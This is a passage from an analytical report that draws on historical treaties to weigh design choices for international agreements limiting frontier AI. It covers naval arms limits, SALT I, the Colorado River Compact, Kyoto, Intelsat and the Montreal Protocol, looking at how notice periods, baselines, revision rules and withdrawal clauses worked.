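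*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) is the main study of why states accept notice periods for withdrawal. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau, among others, for the idea that withdrawal clauses, especially those with long notice periods, can partly offset the temptation to free-ride on other states' cooperation. A right to leave protects a state if other members depart or its own circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from partners that would otherwise take the benefits and leave suddenly. Both should make a cautious government more willing to join.

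Koremenos's results are consistent with this reasoning. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) summarises her finding that notice periods tend to be longer in agreements with an enforcement problem, where each party gains by cheating while the others comply. She also found that waiting periods tend to be longer in agreements with a commitment problem, where a government may later be tempted to break a promise it was wise to make.

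Because cheating on a compute cap could bring such large gains, past practice would favour a long notice period. But the right length depends on how much can change in that time. Twelve months is a much larger share of an AI model's life than of a dam's or a forest's, and one proposal for AI would require only four months' notice. None of the agreements in the sample covers a technology that changes as fast as AI, so the data show whether drafters tend to lengthen or shorten the period but give little help in deciding how long it should be.

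A notice period can also give a country time to reverse its own government's decision to withdraw. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court then held that the executive needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017, before it took effect. Under the MIRI draft, a government that changed its mind in the eleventh month of its notice might already have destroyed the chip clusters it wanted to keep.

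### Investment treaties and the surprise of being sued

The best evidence on whether governments understand what they sign comes from bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Most recent ones also let a foreign company take the host state to arbitration, where private individuals, often commercial lawyers, decide whether the state must pay compensation. A country that agrees to this is dividing jurisdiction, because it gives outsiders the power to judge its laws, regulators and even courts.

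States have signed more than 3,000 investment treaties, most of them in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Poulsen's *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*. The texts closely followed a model dating back to a 1959 treaty between West Germany and Pakistan, but the early treaties left disputes for the two governments to settle, while the later ones gave investors direct access to arbitration. A negotiator who treated the new text as a routine copy of the old one would have missed the arbitration provision, which mattered most.

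By 2015, investors had brought more than 600 known claims against nearly 100 states. States had lost or settled almost three in five of the concluded cases. Few claims concerned outright seizure of property, which had become rare by the end of the 1970s. Investors used the treaties' vague wording to challenge environmental rules, the running of public utilities and many other decisions.

Some awards were very large. In 2003, the Czech Republic had to pay more than $350 million, about as much as its entire health budget. In 2012, a divided tribunal awarded an American company $2.37 billion against Ecuador, almost 7% of the government's budget, although the tribunal found that the company had broken Ecuadorian law. An annulment committee later reduced the award by about 40%. Poulsen acknowledges that cases of this size are extreme.

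For most governments, a ruinous award was unlikely, much like the rare high value in the earlier bargaining example. *When the claim hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2013) found that developing countries' governments often ignored this risk until an investor brought a claim against them. People in experiments likewise neglect a rare disaster when no vivid example comes to mind.

The treaties were so alike that governments should have treated a claim against one country as a warning to the rest. A government that learned mainly from claims against itself was ignoring relevant evidence from other countries, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every state had weighed the risk and accepted it. Giving more weight to its own claims may have been partly reasonable, though, because a government that is sued also learns things about its own ministries and investors that it would not learn from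 a foreign case.

Even careful lawyers could not have predicted how tribunals would read some treaty clauses. In 2003, a tribunal rejected a claim by the Swiss inspection company SGS against Pakistan, reading one clause narrowly because it seemed "susceptible of almost indefinite expansion". Five months later, another tribunal read a very similar clause in SGS's favour in its case against the Philippines. If an AI agreement left an outside body to interpret terms such as "frontier model" or "incident", the parties could face similar uncertainty even if they had studied every line.

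### A rival explanation

Many political scientists and lawyers think governments knew roughly what they were doing when they agreed to arbitration. On this view, a poor country had to persuade investors that it would not change the rules once their factories were built. Arbitration made the promise believable, and governments knowingly accepted a loss of sovereignty in return for more investment.

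Poulsen doubts that the treaties were so essential. In the 1990s, most developing countries already had a strong reason to treat investors well, because they wanted to attract more of them. Companies could also protect themselves by bringing in a local partner, buying insurance against political risk or writing arbitration into their own contracts with the government. Investors also gave the treaties little thought. A survey that the World Bank published in 1991 found that British investors rarely if ever considered the treaties when deciding where to invest, and that Swedish investors hardly knew about them.

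In one exception, the Dutch ambassador to Venezuela reported in 1993 that access to arbitration had been instrumental in Shell's decision to join a large gas project. Later surveys give conflicting results on how much European companies care about treaty protection in China. But Poulsen's evidence is strong enough that the treaties look like a poor bargain for many of the states that signed them.

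A government that made a poor bargain might have fully understood the legal risk and been wrong only about how much investment the treaty would attract. Poulsen and Aisbett's finding is more direct evidence that governments failed to foresee what they were conceding, because it concerns the risk itself. Together, the two works suggest that many governments overestimated the benefits of these treaties and underestimated the legal risks. Governments deciding whether to give up frontier AI in return for promised access could easily make both errors.

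Most of the treaties date from the 1990s and early 2000s, but investors brought most of the known claims years later, which made the errors harder to correct. Reviewers examining a typical treaty in its third year would probably have found no claims against either party and concluded that it was working well. A lack of early problems is therefore weak evidence that an AI agreement is harmless, particularly if its harms appear only when someone invokes a vague clause or a new technology makes an old limit matter.

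### What states did after a claim

Governments that disliked a treaty's results could seek to renegotiate it, leave it, or put up with it. Renegotiation was the mildest option because it changed the rules by agreement and kept the relationship. Research on investment treaties finds that governments with experience of arbitration claims are more likely to seek changes. It is encouraging that governments learn from claims, but they do so after the damage, and they still need a partner willing to reopen the text.

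By 2015, South Africa had begun to end its investment treaties, and Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela had withdrawn from the convention behind the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that handles many investment treaty cases. India ended its treaties with 58 countries soon afterwards. These decisions suggest that some states would have refused the original terms, or held out for better ones, if they had understood them. However, most developing countries stayed and pursued smaller reforms. Some may have judged the treaties acceptable, while others may have feared that leaving would deter investors.

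Refusing to pay an arbitration award was riskier than leaving a treaty, and most governments complied with awards promptly. When Argentina at first refused to pay several American companies, the United States suspended trade benefits and tried to block its credit from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Argentina eventually paid five companies half a billion dollars. A state that depended on the United States for chips as well as credit would find it even harder to refuse.

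Leaving a treaty often failed to end a state's obligations. Helfer notes that investors kept bringing claims against Venezuela at ICSID after it withdrew. Many investment treaties also contain a survival clause, which protects existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Lawyers sometimes call this a sunset clause, but they also use that name for a clause that ends an agreement on a set date.

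The Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement that protects energy investments, continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, as Huikuri points out. Italy left on 1 January 2016, so investments made there before that date remain protected until 2036. In 2017, the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim under the treaty because Italy had refused to let it develop an oil field off the Adriatic coast. A tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest in 2022. An annulment committee set the award aside in 2025 for reasons that concerned one of the arbitrators, but by then Italy had spent eight years defending itself.

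The parties to a treaty can cancel its survival clause if they all agree, as 23 members of the European Union did in 2020 when they ended the investment treaties among themselves. A country that withdraws on its own can't cancel the clause and stays bound by it.

Survival clauses protect people who spent money in reliance on the treaty. A clause that kept a chip supplier's obligations in force for some years would prevent the hold-up described earlier. But if the same clause kept a cap on the buyer's own chips in force for 20 years, a state that left in 2030 would have to observe the cap until 2050. Drafters could avoid this by letting only the duty to supply existing data centres survive, so that the departing state could start building for itself at once.

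## Past agreements whose divisions had unforeseen effects

Histories of individual treaties sometimes show what the negotiators expected, which statistics on treaty clauses cannot. Five especially well-documented agreements divided warships, missile launchers, a river, seabed minerals and carbon emissions. Each had effects that at least some signatories came to regret.

These cases are well known largely because something went wrong, so they do not show how often such divisions go wrong. No one knows what would have happened without the agreements. For example, a navy that did badly under a treaty might have done worse in an unlimited arms race.

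### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Carriers (tons) | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines |
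|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, each | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total limit |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total limit |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total limit |

The negotiators knew they were leaving smaller ships outside the ratios. The United States had wanted to include them, but France resisted. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute grew so heated that the conference dropped every limit on the number and total tonnage of these ships. It limited each ship only to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, a ceiling based on Britain's Hawkins-class cruisers. The lack of a limit on numbers suited Britain, which wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire, according to Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous history site.

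The 10,000-ton ceiling then became the standard size for cruisers. The main powers built up to the limit because a 7,000-ton cruiser risked meeting a 10,000-ton one. Britain had kept the right to build as many cruisers as it liked, but it could not afford seventy of that size. It sought a lower ceiling at Geneva in 1927, where the talks failed, and again in London in 1930.

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) limited both battleships and carriers, but as the U.S. Navy's official history points out, the allowances for battleships were mostly full and those for carriers mostly empty. Article IX also let each power build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons, using ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two unfinished capital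 ships into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Most admirals in 1922 thought of carriers as scouts for the battleships. By 1941 carriers were becoming more important than battleships, so the battleship ratio, which the negotiators had fought over most, was no longer a good measure of relative naval strength.

The definition of a carrier also had a gap, because it covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons, to stay outside its quota. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, closed the gap by counting carriers of any size. It also capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan.

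Britain's cruiser problem comes closest to meeting the three tests for a locked-in unforeseen concession. Its negotiators apparently did not expect the ceiling to become a standard, and the disadvantage was serious enough that Britain reopened the subject twice. But the parties mostly repaired the problem within eight years, and the treaty itself was easy to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that any party could end it after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936.

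A more serious American concession fails the first test because its danger was foreseen. In Article XIX, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which helped persuade Japan to accept the lower ratio. American naval officers warned at the time that the promise would make the islands very hard to defend, and the U.S. government accepted that risk. Japan captured the islands in 1941 and 1942.

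Japan's bargain is harder to classify because its delegation disagreed about it. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that mutual limits could favour Japan, since they would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought Japan needed 70% of American tonnage and that 60% was dangerous. Katō Kanji's faction later gained control of the navy and pushed for withdrawal. Japan therefore rejected the treaty at least as much because different people were judging its terms as because of any unforeseen effect.

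Historians have defended the treaty on grounds similar to the minister's. The United States had far more steel and shipyards than Japan, so an open race might well have left Japan with less than 60%. Emily Goldman argues in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) that the treaty restrained rivalry in the 1920s because the powers combined it with a political settlement in the Pacific. The cruiser competition that followed was also much cheaper than the battleship competition it replaced. The United States did not build up to its allowances until the mid-1930s, so its naval weakness owed more to Congress's reluctance to spend than to the limits.

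### Launchers frozen, warheads free

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972 with an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The limits were roughly 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The agreement left out bombers, where the United States was ahead, and did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

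That number was about to rise steeply. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. Together they carried

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads

on 1,046 launchers. The American launcher count had not gone up at all.

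Many people had predicted this. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of these weapons. The two governments then exchanged proposals that neither could expect the other to accept. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, which would have left it free to test and catch up. American officials knew they were several years ahead and decided to keep their lead.

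They were less careful about what would happen when it ran out. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from 1975. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, which had mattered little while each carried a single warhead. With MIRVs, 308 of the largest type, the SS-18, could carry about ten warheads each, or about 3,080 in all, nearly three for every American missile silo. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that a first strike could destroy most of the silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

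The agreement barred both countries from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant, which made the problem worse. The American delegation recorded its own definition, the Soviet delegation did not accept it, and the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a much bigger missile than the one it replaced. Some senators felt cheated, although the American negotiators had known since 1972 that their definition was not binding.

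The White House therefore knowingly took a risk by accepting no limit on warheads, though it misjudged the size of that risk. The effects certainly mattered. The result on the third test is mixed. The agreement ran for only five years and formally expired in October 1977, but neither side would give up the warheads it had built in the meantime. A second agreement, in 1979, would have limited missiles with MIRVs, but the Senate never approved it. The two countries had no binding cap on warheads until the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, took effect in 1994. An early end date would do little for an AI agreement if the parties could build something during its term that they would refuse to dismantle.

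Defenders of SALT I point out that in 1972 the United States had no programme to add launchers, while the Soviet Union had added more than 200 land-based ones a year in the late 1960s. Without a freeze, another five years at that pace would have produced a thousand more silos, each of which might later have held a missile with MIRVs. This is an upper estimate, because Soviet construction was already slowing. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration wanted to limit numbers, where Moscow was gaining, and compete on technology, where Washington led.

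The 1972 SALT I freeze on missile launchers did not start the competition in MIRVs, which the United States had tested in 1968 and deployed in 1970. It did give both sides another reason to put more warheads on each launcher. A cap on compute that left algorithms and data unrestricted would give AI developers a similar reason to work harder on them.

### A river smaller than its shares

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 is an agreement among seven American states, but the United States also promised part of the river's water to Mexico in a 1944 treaty. Both divisions rest on an overestimate of the river's flow.

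The compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), "in perpetuity". An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. The 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million. The compact also allowed the Lower Basin a further million, mainly to account for tributaries in Arizona.

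Engineers disagreed about the river's average flow. Most of the figures below come from two sets of lecture slides based on the work of Eric Kuhn, a former water manager, and John Fleck, a writer on western water. One is the Colorado River District's *Science be Dammed* (2021), and the other is a University of Colorado presentation with the same title.

| Estimate | Years covered | Million acre-feet a year |
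|---|---|---|
| Arthur Powell Davis, 1923 | 1903–1920 | 18.1 |
| Report by Delph Carpenter, Colorado's negotiator | | 17.5 |
| Colorado River Commission, which drafted the compact | | 16.4 |
| E. C. LaRue, 1925 | 1875–1922 | About 15 |
| Herman Stabler, 1923 | 1878–1920 | 14.3 |
| Average since 2000 | | About 12.4 |

The higher estimates relied on two unusually wet decades. Kuhn and Fleck (2019) argue in *Science be Dammed* that the available science already pointed to a river of about 15 million acre-feet, and they call the traditional account, in which the negotiators did their best with a short record, largely a myth. In an essay for The Revelator, an environmental news site, they argue that decision-makers had data on the earlier, drier years and chose not to use them. Cronkite News reports that one motive was to make it easier to win support for the compact at home, since a higher estimate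 meant no state had to give up its plans.

The evidence is stronger against Congress than against the negotiators. Inkstain's *a book arrived at my house yesterday by post* (2019) recalls that LaRue, a government hydrologist, warned in 1916 that the river could not irrigate all the irrigable land in its basin. But that is a weaker claim than saying it could not supply 16.5 million acre-feet, and the full estimates by Stabler and LaRue appeared only after the states had signed. By 1928, however, Congress had a review of the project that it had requested from a board of engineers under William Sibert, a retired general. Inkstain's *From "The Great Mistake" to "Science Be Dammed"* (2019) describes the board's finding that, after evaporation and water for Mexico, too little would be left for the shares in the compact, but Congress still approved it.

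Nobody in the 1920s foresaw the warming that has since dried the basin. The shares exceed the long-run average flow of about 14.8 million acre-feet by 1.7 million, and the average since 2000 by 4.1 million. Somewhat less than half of today's gap could therefore have been found when Congress ratified the compact, and the rest developed later.

Under the compact's wording, the Upper Basin states bear most of the shortfall. They promised not to deplete the flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point, below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years, or 7.5 million a year on average. On Carpenter's figure, this would leave them 10 million a year, more than their full share. On recent flows it leaves 4.9 million, and only about 4.2 million if they must also supply half of Mexico's water. If the compact had equally divided the water left after Mexico's share, each basin would now get about 5.5 million. A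 party that guarantees another a fixed quantity takes on most of the error in the forecast, which is an argument for writing an AI quota as a percentage if the total is uncertain.

The drafters planned for a later revision that would let the states divide any remaining water after October 1963, but the text, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 37-61-101*, had no procedure for sharing a shortage. The omission caused little trouble for decades because the Upper Basin did not use its whole share and the reservoirs were large. By summer 2026, the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since May 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026).

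The seven states have failed to agree on cuts, missing deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026, as CBS News' *Lower Basin states reject agreement on management of Colorado River* reported. The Upper Basin offered no new mandatory cuts. According to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026), the Upper Basin says its users already get less water because less snow melts, while the law still requires them to send a fixed amount downstream. The federal government then imposed its own framework, which allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin but sets only voluntary targets upstream.

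Nevada sued in August 2026, and Arizona asked to join the suit in October. Arizona also says it may sue the upstream states over the water they owe, but had not done so when KJZZ published *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026).

Arizona, California and Nevada meanwhile proposed to spread the cuts more evenly among themselves. California would have to save 440,000 acre-feet, and its water agencies could not agree on who should save it, according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026). The three states still sent a draft to the federal government in late November. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported that the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, was not part of the plan as of 2 December. The plan is due to start on 1 January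 2027.

The international part of the division has been easier to adjust. A joint US–Mexican commission that dates from 1889 can conclude supplementary agreements under the 1944 treaty, and the treaty allows proportional cuts in an extraordinary drought. On 2 September 2026 the two countries signed a supplementary agreement that reduces Mexico's deliveries by 250,000 acre-feet, or about 17%, in each of the next two years, according to KUNC's *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water* (2026). El Universal's *Tratado de Aguas con EU reduce el suministro* (2026) quotes an estimate that the cut could affect about 40,000 hectares of Mexican farmland, once transfers to cities are included.

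Of the five cases, the compact comes closest to passing all three tests. The states did not expect the river to carry so little water, although they could have learned part of this. If the upstream states had known, they would surely have refused to promise a fixed quantity. The compact can end only if all seven states agree, so any state that the present terms favour can block this.

### Mining rules for a market that did not arrive

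In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments expected companies to start mining the deep ocean floor soon for potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that an international seabed agency could have a gross income of around $6 billion a year by 1975.

Negotiators wrote Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, to manage that boom. It put the minerals beyond national waters under an International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine would have to survey an area big enough for two mines and give up half of it. The Authority could keep that half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners might also have to sell technology to the Enterprise. Each mining company would owe a fixed fee of $1 million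 a year, even before it produced anything.

Part XI also limited seabed output to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. In simplified form, seabed miners could together produce as much nickel each year as annual world demand had risen over about five years before the first mine opened, plus 60% of any rise afterwards. If demand were 700,000 tonnes at the start of those five years and grew by 3% a year, the limit would be about 111,000 tonnes when the first mine opened and about 189,000 five years later. The first 38,000 tonnes would be reserved for the Enterprise.

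Metal prices then fell, and by 2024 no company had begun commercial mining in the international area. The fixed fee would have taken money from firms that had no revenue, and the production ceiling, meant to protect land-based miners, had no seabed production to limit.

Some governments had objected from the start, though mostly on other grounds. The United States voted against the Convention in 1982, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign it. The United States disliked the compulsory sale of technology and a provision that would let three quarters of the parties later amend the mining rules for everyone. These states had read the terms and refused them, so they made no unforeseen concession. It was mainly developing countries that misjudged the bargain, having ratified it in the hope of revenue and technology.

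The parties corrected Part XI before it did much harm. The Convention was due to enter into force a year after its sixtieth ratification, which came in November 1993. Almost all of the sixty ratifying states were developing countries, and they faced running an expensive new organisation without the richest states. In July 1994, after four years of consultations, the General Assembly adopted an agreement that was presented as implementing Part XI but rewrote it. The new text removed the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the fixed annual fee. It also postponed the Enterprise's independent operations and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The new text would prevail wherever it conflicted with Part XI.

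The drafters also made the new agreement easy to accept. Many states that had already ratified the Convention could sign the agreement and become bound a year later unless they objected. This avoided the Convention's amendment procedure, which would have been much slower.

The seabed case therefore fails the test of being hard to undo, and it does not clearly pass the test of importance, since nobody was mining. The lack of mining also made Part XI easier to change, because no state had built an industry that depended on it and few had much to lose. An AI agreement would rarely be as easy to change, because firms would reorganise around its quotas within months. Drafters who wanted to test their forecasts without much disruption would have to do so before the limits took effect.

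The correction also had a downside for many developing countries. They had accepted the Convention as a package, agreeing to the navigation rules that the naval powers wanted in return for a favourable seabed regime. In 1994 they gave up much of what they had gained on the seabed, while the navigation rules stayed the same. They may have lost little of practical value, but the episode shows that a revision can take back what one group of states gained from a bargain while other states keep their gains.

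### A fixed list and a fixed baseline

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set greenhouse gas quotas for industrialised countries but not developing ones. It took its list of industrialised countries from Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention, which named the former Soviet bloc and the countries then in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Most quotas were a percentage of a country's 1990 emissions. A country that emitted less than its quota in 2008–2012 could sell the surplus to one that emitted more.

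The list soon became outdated. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither received a target. Kyoto never limited China's carbon dioxide emissions, which roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2012 and passed those of the United States. A country could be added to the list only with its consent, and few had much reason to accept a target.

Critics had foreseen this. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also setting limits for developing countries. Other governments had deliberately exempted developing countries because they believed rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. The speed of China's growth was more surprising, and few forecasters had expected the surge in its coal use after 2002.

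The 1990 baseline gave Russia and Ukraine far more allowances than they needed. Both received quotas equal to their full 1990 emissions, although their economies had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. Ukraine had emitted about 920 million tonnes in 1990, so it received 4.6 billion tonnes of allowances for the five years, but it emitted only about 2 billion. Russia's surplus was even larger, at nearly 6 billion tonnes. Anyone who bought the surplus allowances to cover extra emissions would be paying for reductions that had already happened for other reasons.

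The negotiators also knew about this surplus, which critics were already calling "hot air". Some governments expected the two economies to recover and use up much of it. Others regarded it as a concession needed to get Russia to take part, and that concession proved worthwhile in 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. Kyoto could enter into force only if it was ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which accounted for 36%, it could not reach that level unless Russia joined.

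America's departure also made the surplus harder to absorb, since the United States would probably have been the largest buyer. By 2012, countries had around 13 billion tonnes of unused allowances. The damage was smaller than this suggests, because many governments avoided buying surplus allowances and Russia sold very few. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in a 2016 review that only nine of the 36 countries that fully participated had emitted more than their quotas and needed to buy allowances or credits.

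Repairing the Kyoto Protocol was slow. In 2012, the parties agreed in Doha on an amendment that set a second round of quotas for 2013–2020. It cancelled any new allowance that exceeded a country's recent emissions, and several likely buyers promised not to buy the old surplus. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus protested, and Russia took no quota for the second round. The amendment did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, by contrast, could tighten existing limits without a new round of ratifications.

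Kyoto's division of countries was therefore more clearly hard to undo than unforeseen. The parties knew that the list exempted fast-growing countries and that the baseline favoured Russia and Ukraine, but they underestimated how much each would matter. They later added a few small countries to the list, such as Malta and Cyprus, but never extended it to large emerging economies such as China. Governments replaced the whole approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target.

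Negotiators would be tempted to use a similar baseline for compute, because setting quotas from each country's stock of chips on a given date would avoid arguments about need. But a country whose chips were about to become obsolete would then receive allowances it had little use for, while one just starting to build data centres would be held near zero. Both governments would probably see this when they signed. Without an agreed date for recalculating the quotas, the country with the surplus would have little reason to give it up later.

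## How revision, expiry and withdrawal worked in past agreements

Negotiators have provided for change through interim terms, limits that the parties can adjust by vote, review conferences, end dates and rights to leave. Such clauses can prove useless when a government needs them. A few well-known cases help explain why each type has worked or failed.

### Intelsat: giving up a majority

In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's AGI project. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), each member's share of the votes depended on its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United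 States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the votes of later members guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Comsat, a company Congress created in 1962, managed the satellites.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to its own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. But if the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead without any European votes.

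In return for these terms, the United States agreed to call a conference on permanent ones. Talks began in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out.

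The United States could have kept its majority by refusing to agree to new terms. The interim terms stayed in force until a definitive agreement replaced them, and that agreement needed the support of members holding two thirds of the investment shares. US negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

But by 1969 the United States already had most of what it wanted. It had worried that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build medium-altitude satellites that served mainly rich countries. Intelsat instead built geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need only fairly simple ground stations. It covered every continent in time for the moon landing, and after that a majority of the votes mattered less. The United States also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and to agree on radio frequencies in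 an international body where each country had one vote. Breaking its promise would also have spoiled the propaganda victory over the Soviet Union that was a large part of the project's purpose.

Both sides had also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was promising to accept a weaker position later, when it expected to be weaker anyway. The leader in AI might instead expect its lead to grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that if American dominance grew, the United States might be less willing to make such a trade.

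Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, and the United States made the most important technical choices during that time. A country with an interim majority in an AGI project could likewise decide what to build, and perhaps who controls it, well before negotiations over the permanent terms ended.

The new voting shares also left other sources of American influence in place. European countries still relied on American rockets to launch large communications satellites. In 1974, NASA launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only after the two governments had agreed not to use it commercially. Similarly, a state that won a larger vote in an AI project might still depend on another country's chips.

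### The Montreal Protocol: changing limits by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. By 1992, the parties had decided that these countries should stop using them almost entirely by 1996. Article 2.9 allowed them to do this without ratifying a new treaty, because it lets the parties adjust the limits on any chemical the protocol already controls.

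Under the Montreal Protocol, governments must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them, according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, most of which were to bind all parties from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

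A proposal needs two thirds of the votes and must also meet a second condition. Originally, the parties in favour had to account for at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users great influence. In 1990, the parties replaced this condition with a double majority, which requires the support of more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. For example, if 150 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal supported by all the developing countries and 20 of the others fails despite having 85% of the votes, because most of the others did not support it.

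To control a new chemical under the Montreal Protocol, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, from the UN's environment programme (UNEP), records that delegates preparing the first changes to the protocol had to write two texts, an amendment for ratification and a decision containing the adjustments. The amendments have been much slower to take effect than the adjustments. UNEP's *Decision III/1* lists decisions on ratification from most of the annual meetings since 1991. The Kigali Amendment, adopted in 2016 to limit refrigerants that warm the climate, took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

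The parties also used the Kigali Amendment to widen the scope of adjustments, a change they could make only through the slower amendment procedure. The amendment's text, as published by the Government of Canada, lets them adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate, as well as those for how strongly it damages ozone.

States had good reasons to accept the Montreal Protocol's rule that other parties could outvote them. The rule applied only to chemicals they had already agreed to control, and the parties had to consult scientific, technical and economic assessments at least every four years. Companies were finding affordable substitutes, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. After four years under the limits, a party could also withdraw on a year's notice, though none has.

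Most adjustments have tightened the limits, but the parties can also loosen them. In 2018, they allowed small continuing uses of some ozone-damaging chemicals, including in existing fire-fighting equipment. Loosening may matter just as much in an AI agreement, because a cap based on an exaggerated fear would do more harm each year.

If a compute cap could be changed by adjustment, no single party could block a higher limit, as each in effect can under ordinary treaty law. But states would sign without knowing how strict the limits would become, as they would under the MIRI draft. The double majority at least gives smaller states some protection, and the MIRI draft has no similar rule.

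American law is another possible obstacle. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not enforceable in American courts, because treating it as law would raise serious constitutional problems. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but similar objections might arise if the United States joined a treaty that let other countries change the legal limits on American AI companies by vote.

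### The UN Charter: a review that the veto made pointless

The founders of the United Nations gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its substantive decisions. Many smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. As a concession, the sponsoring powers added Article 109(3), which made it easier to hold a conference to review the Charter after ten years.

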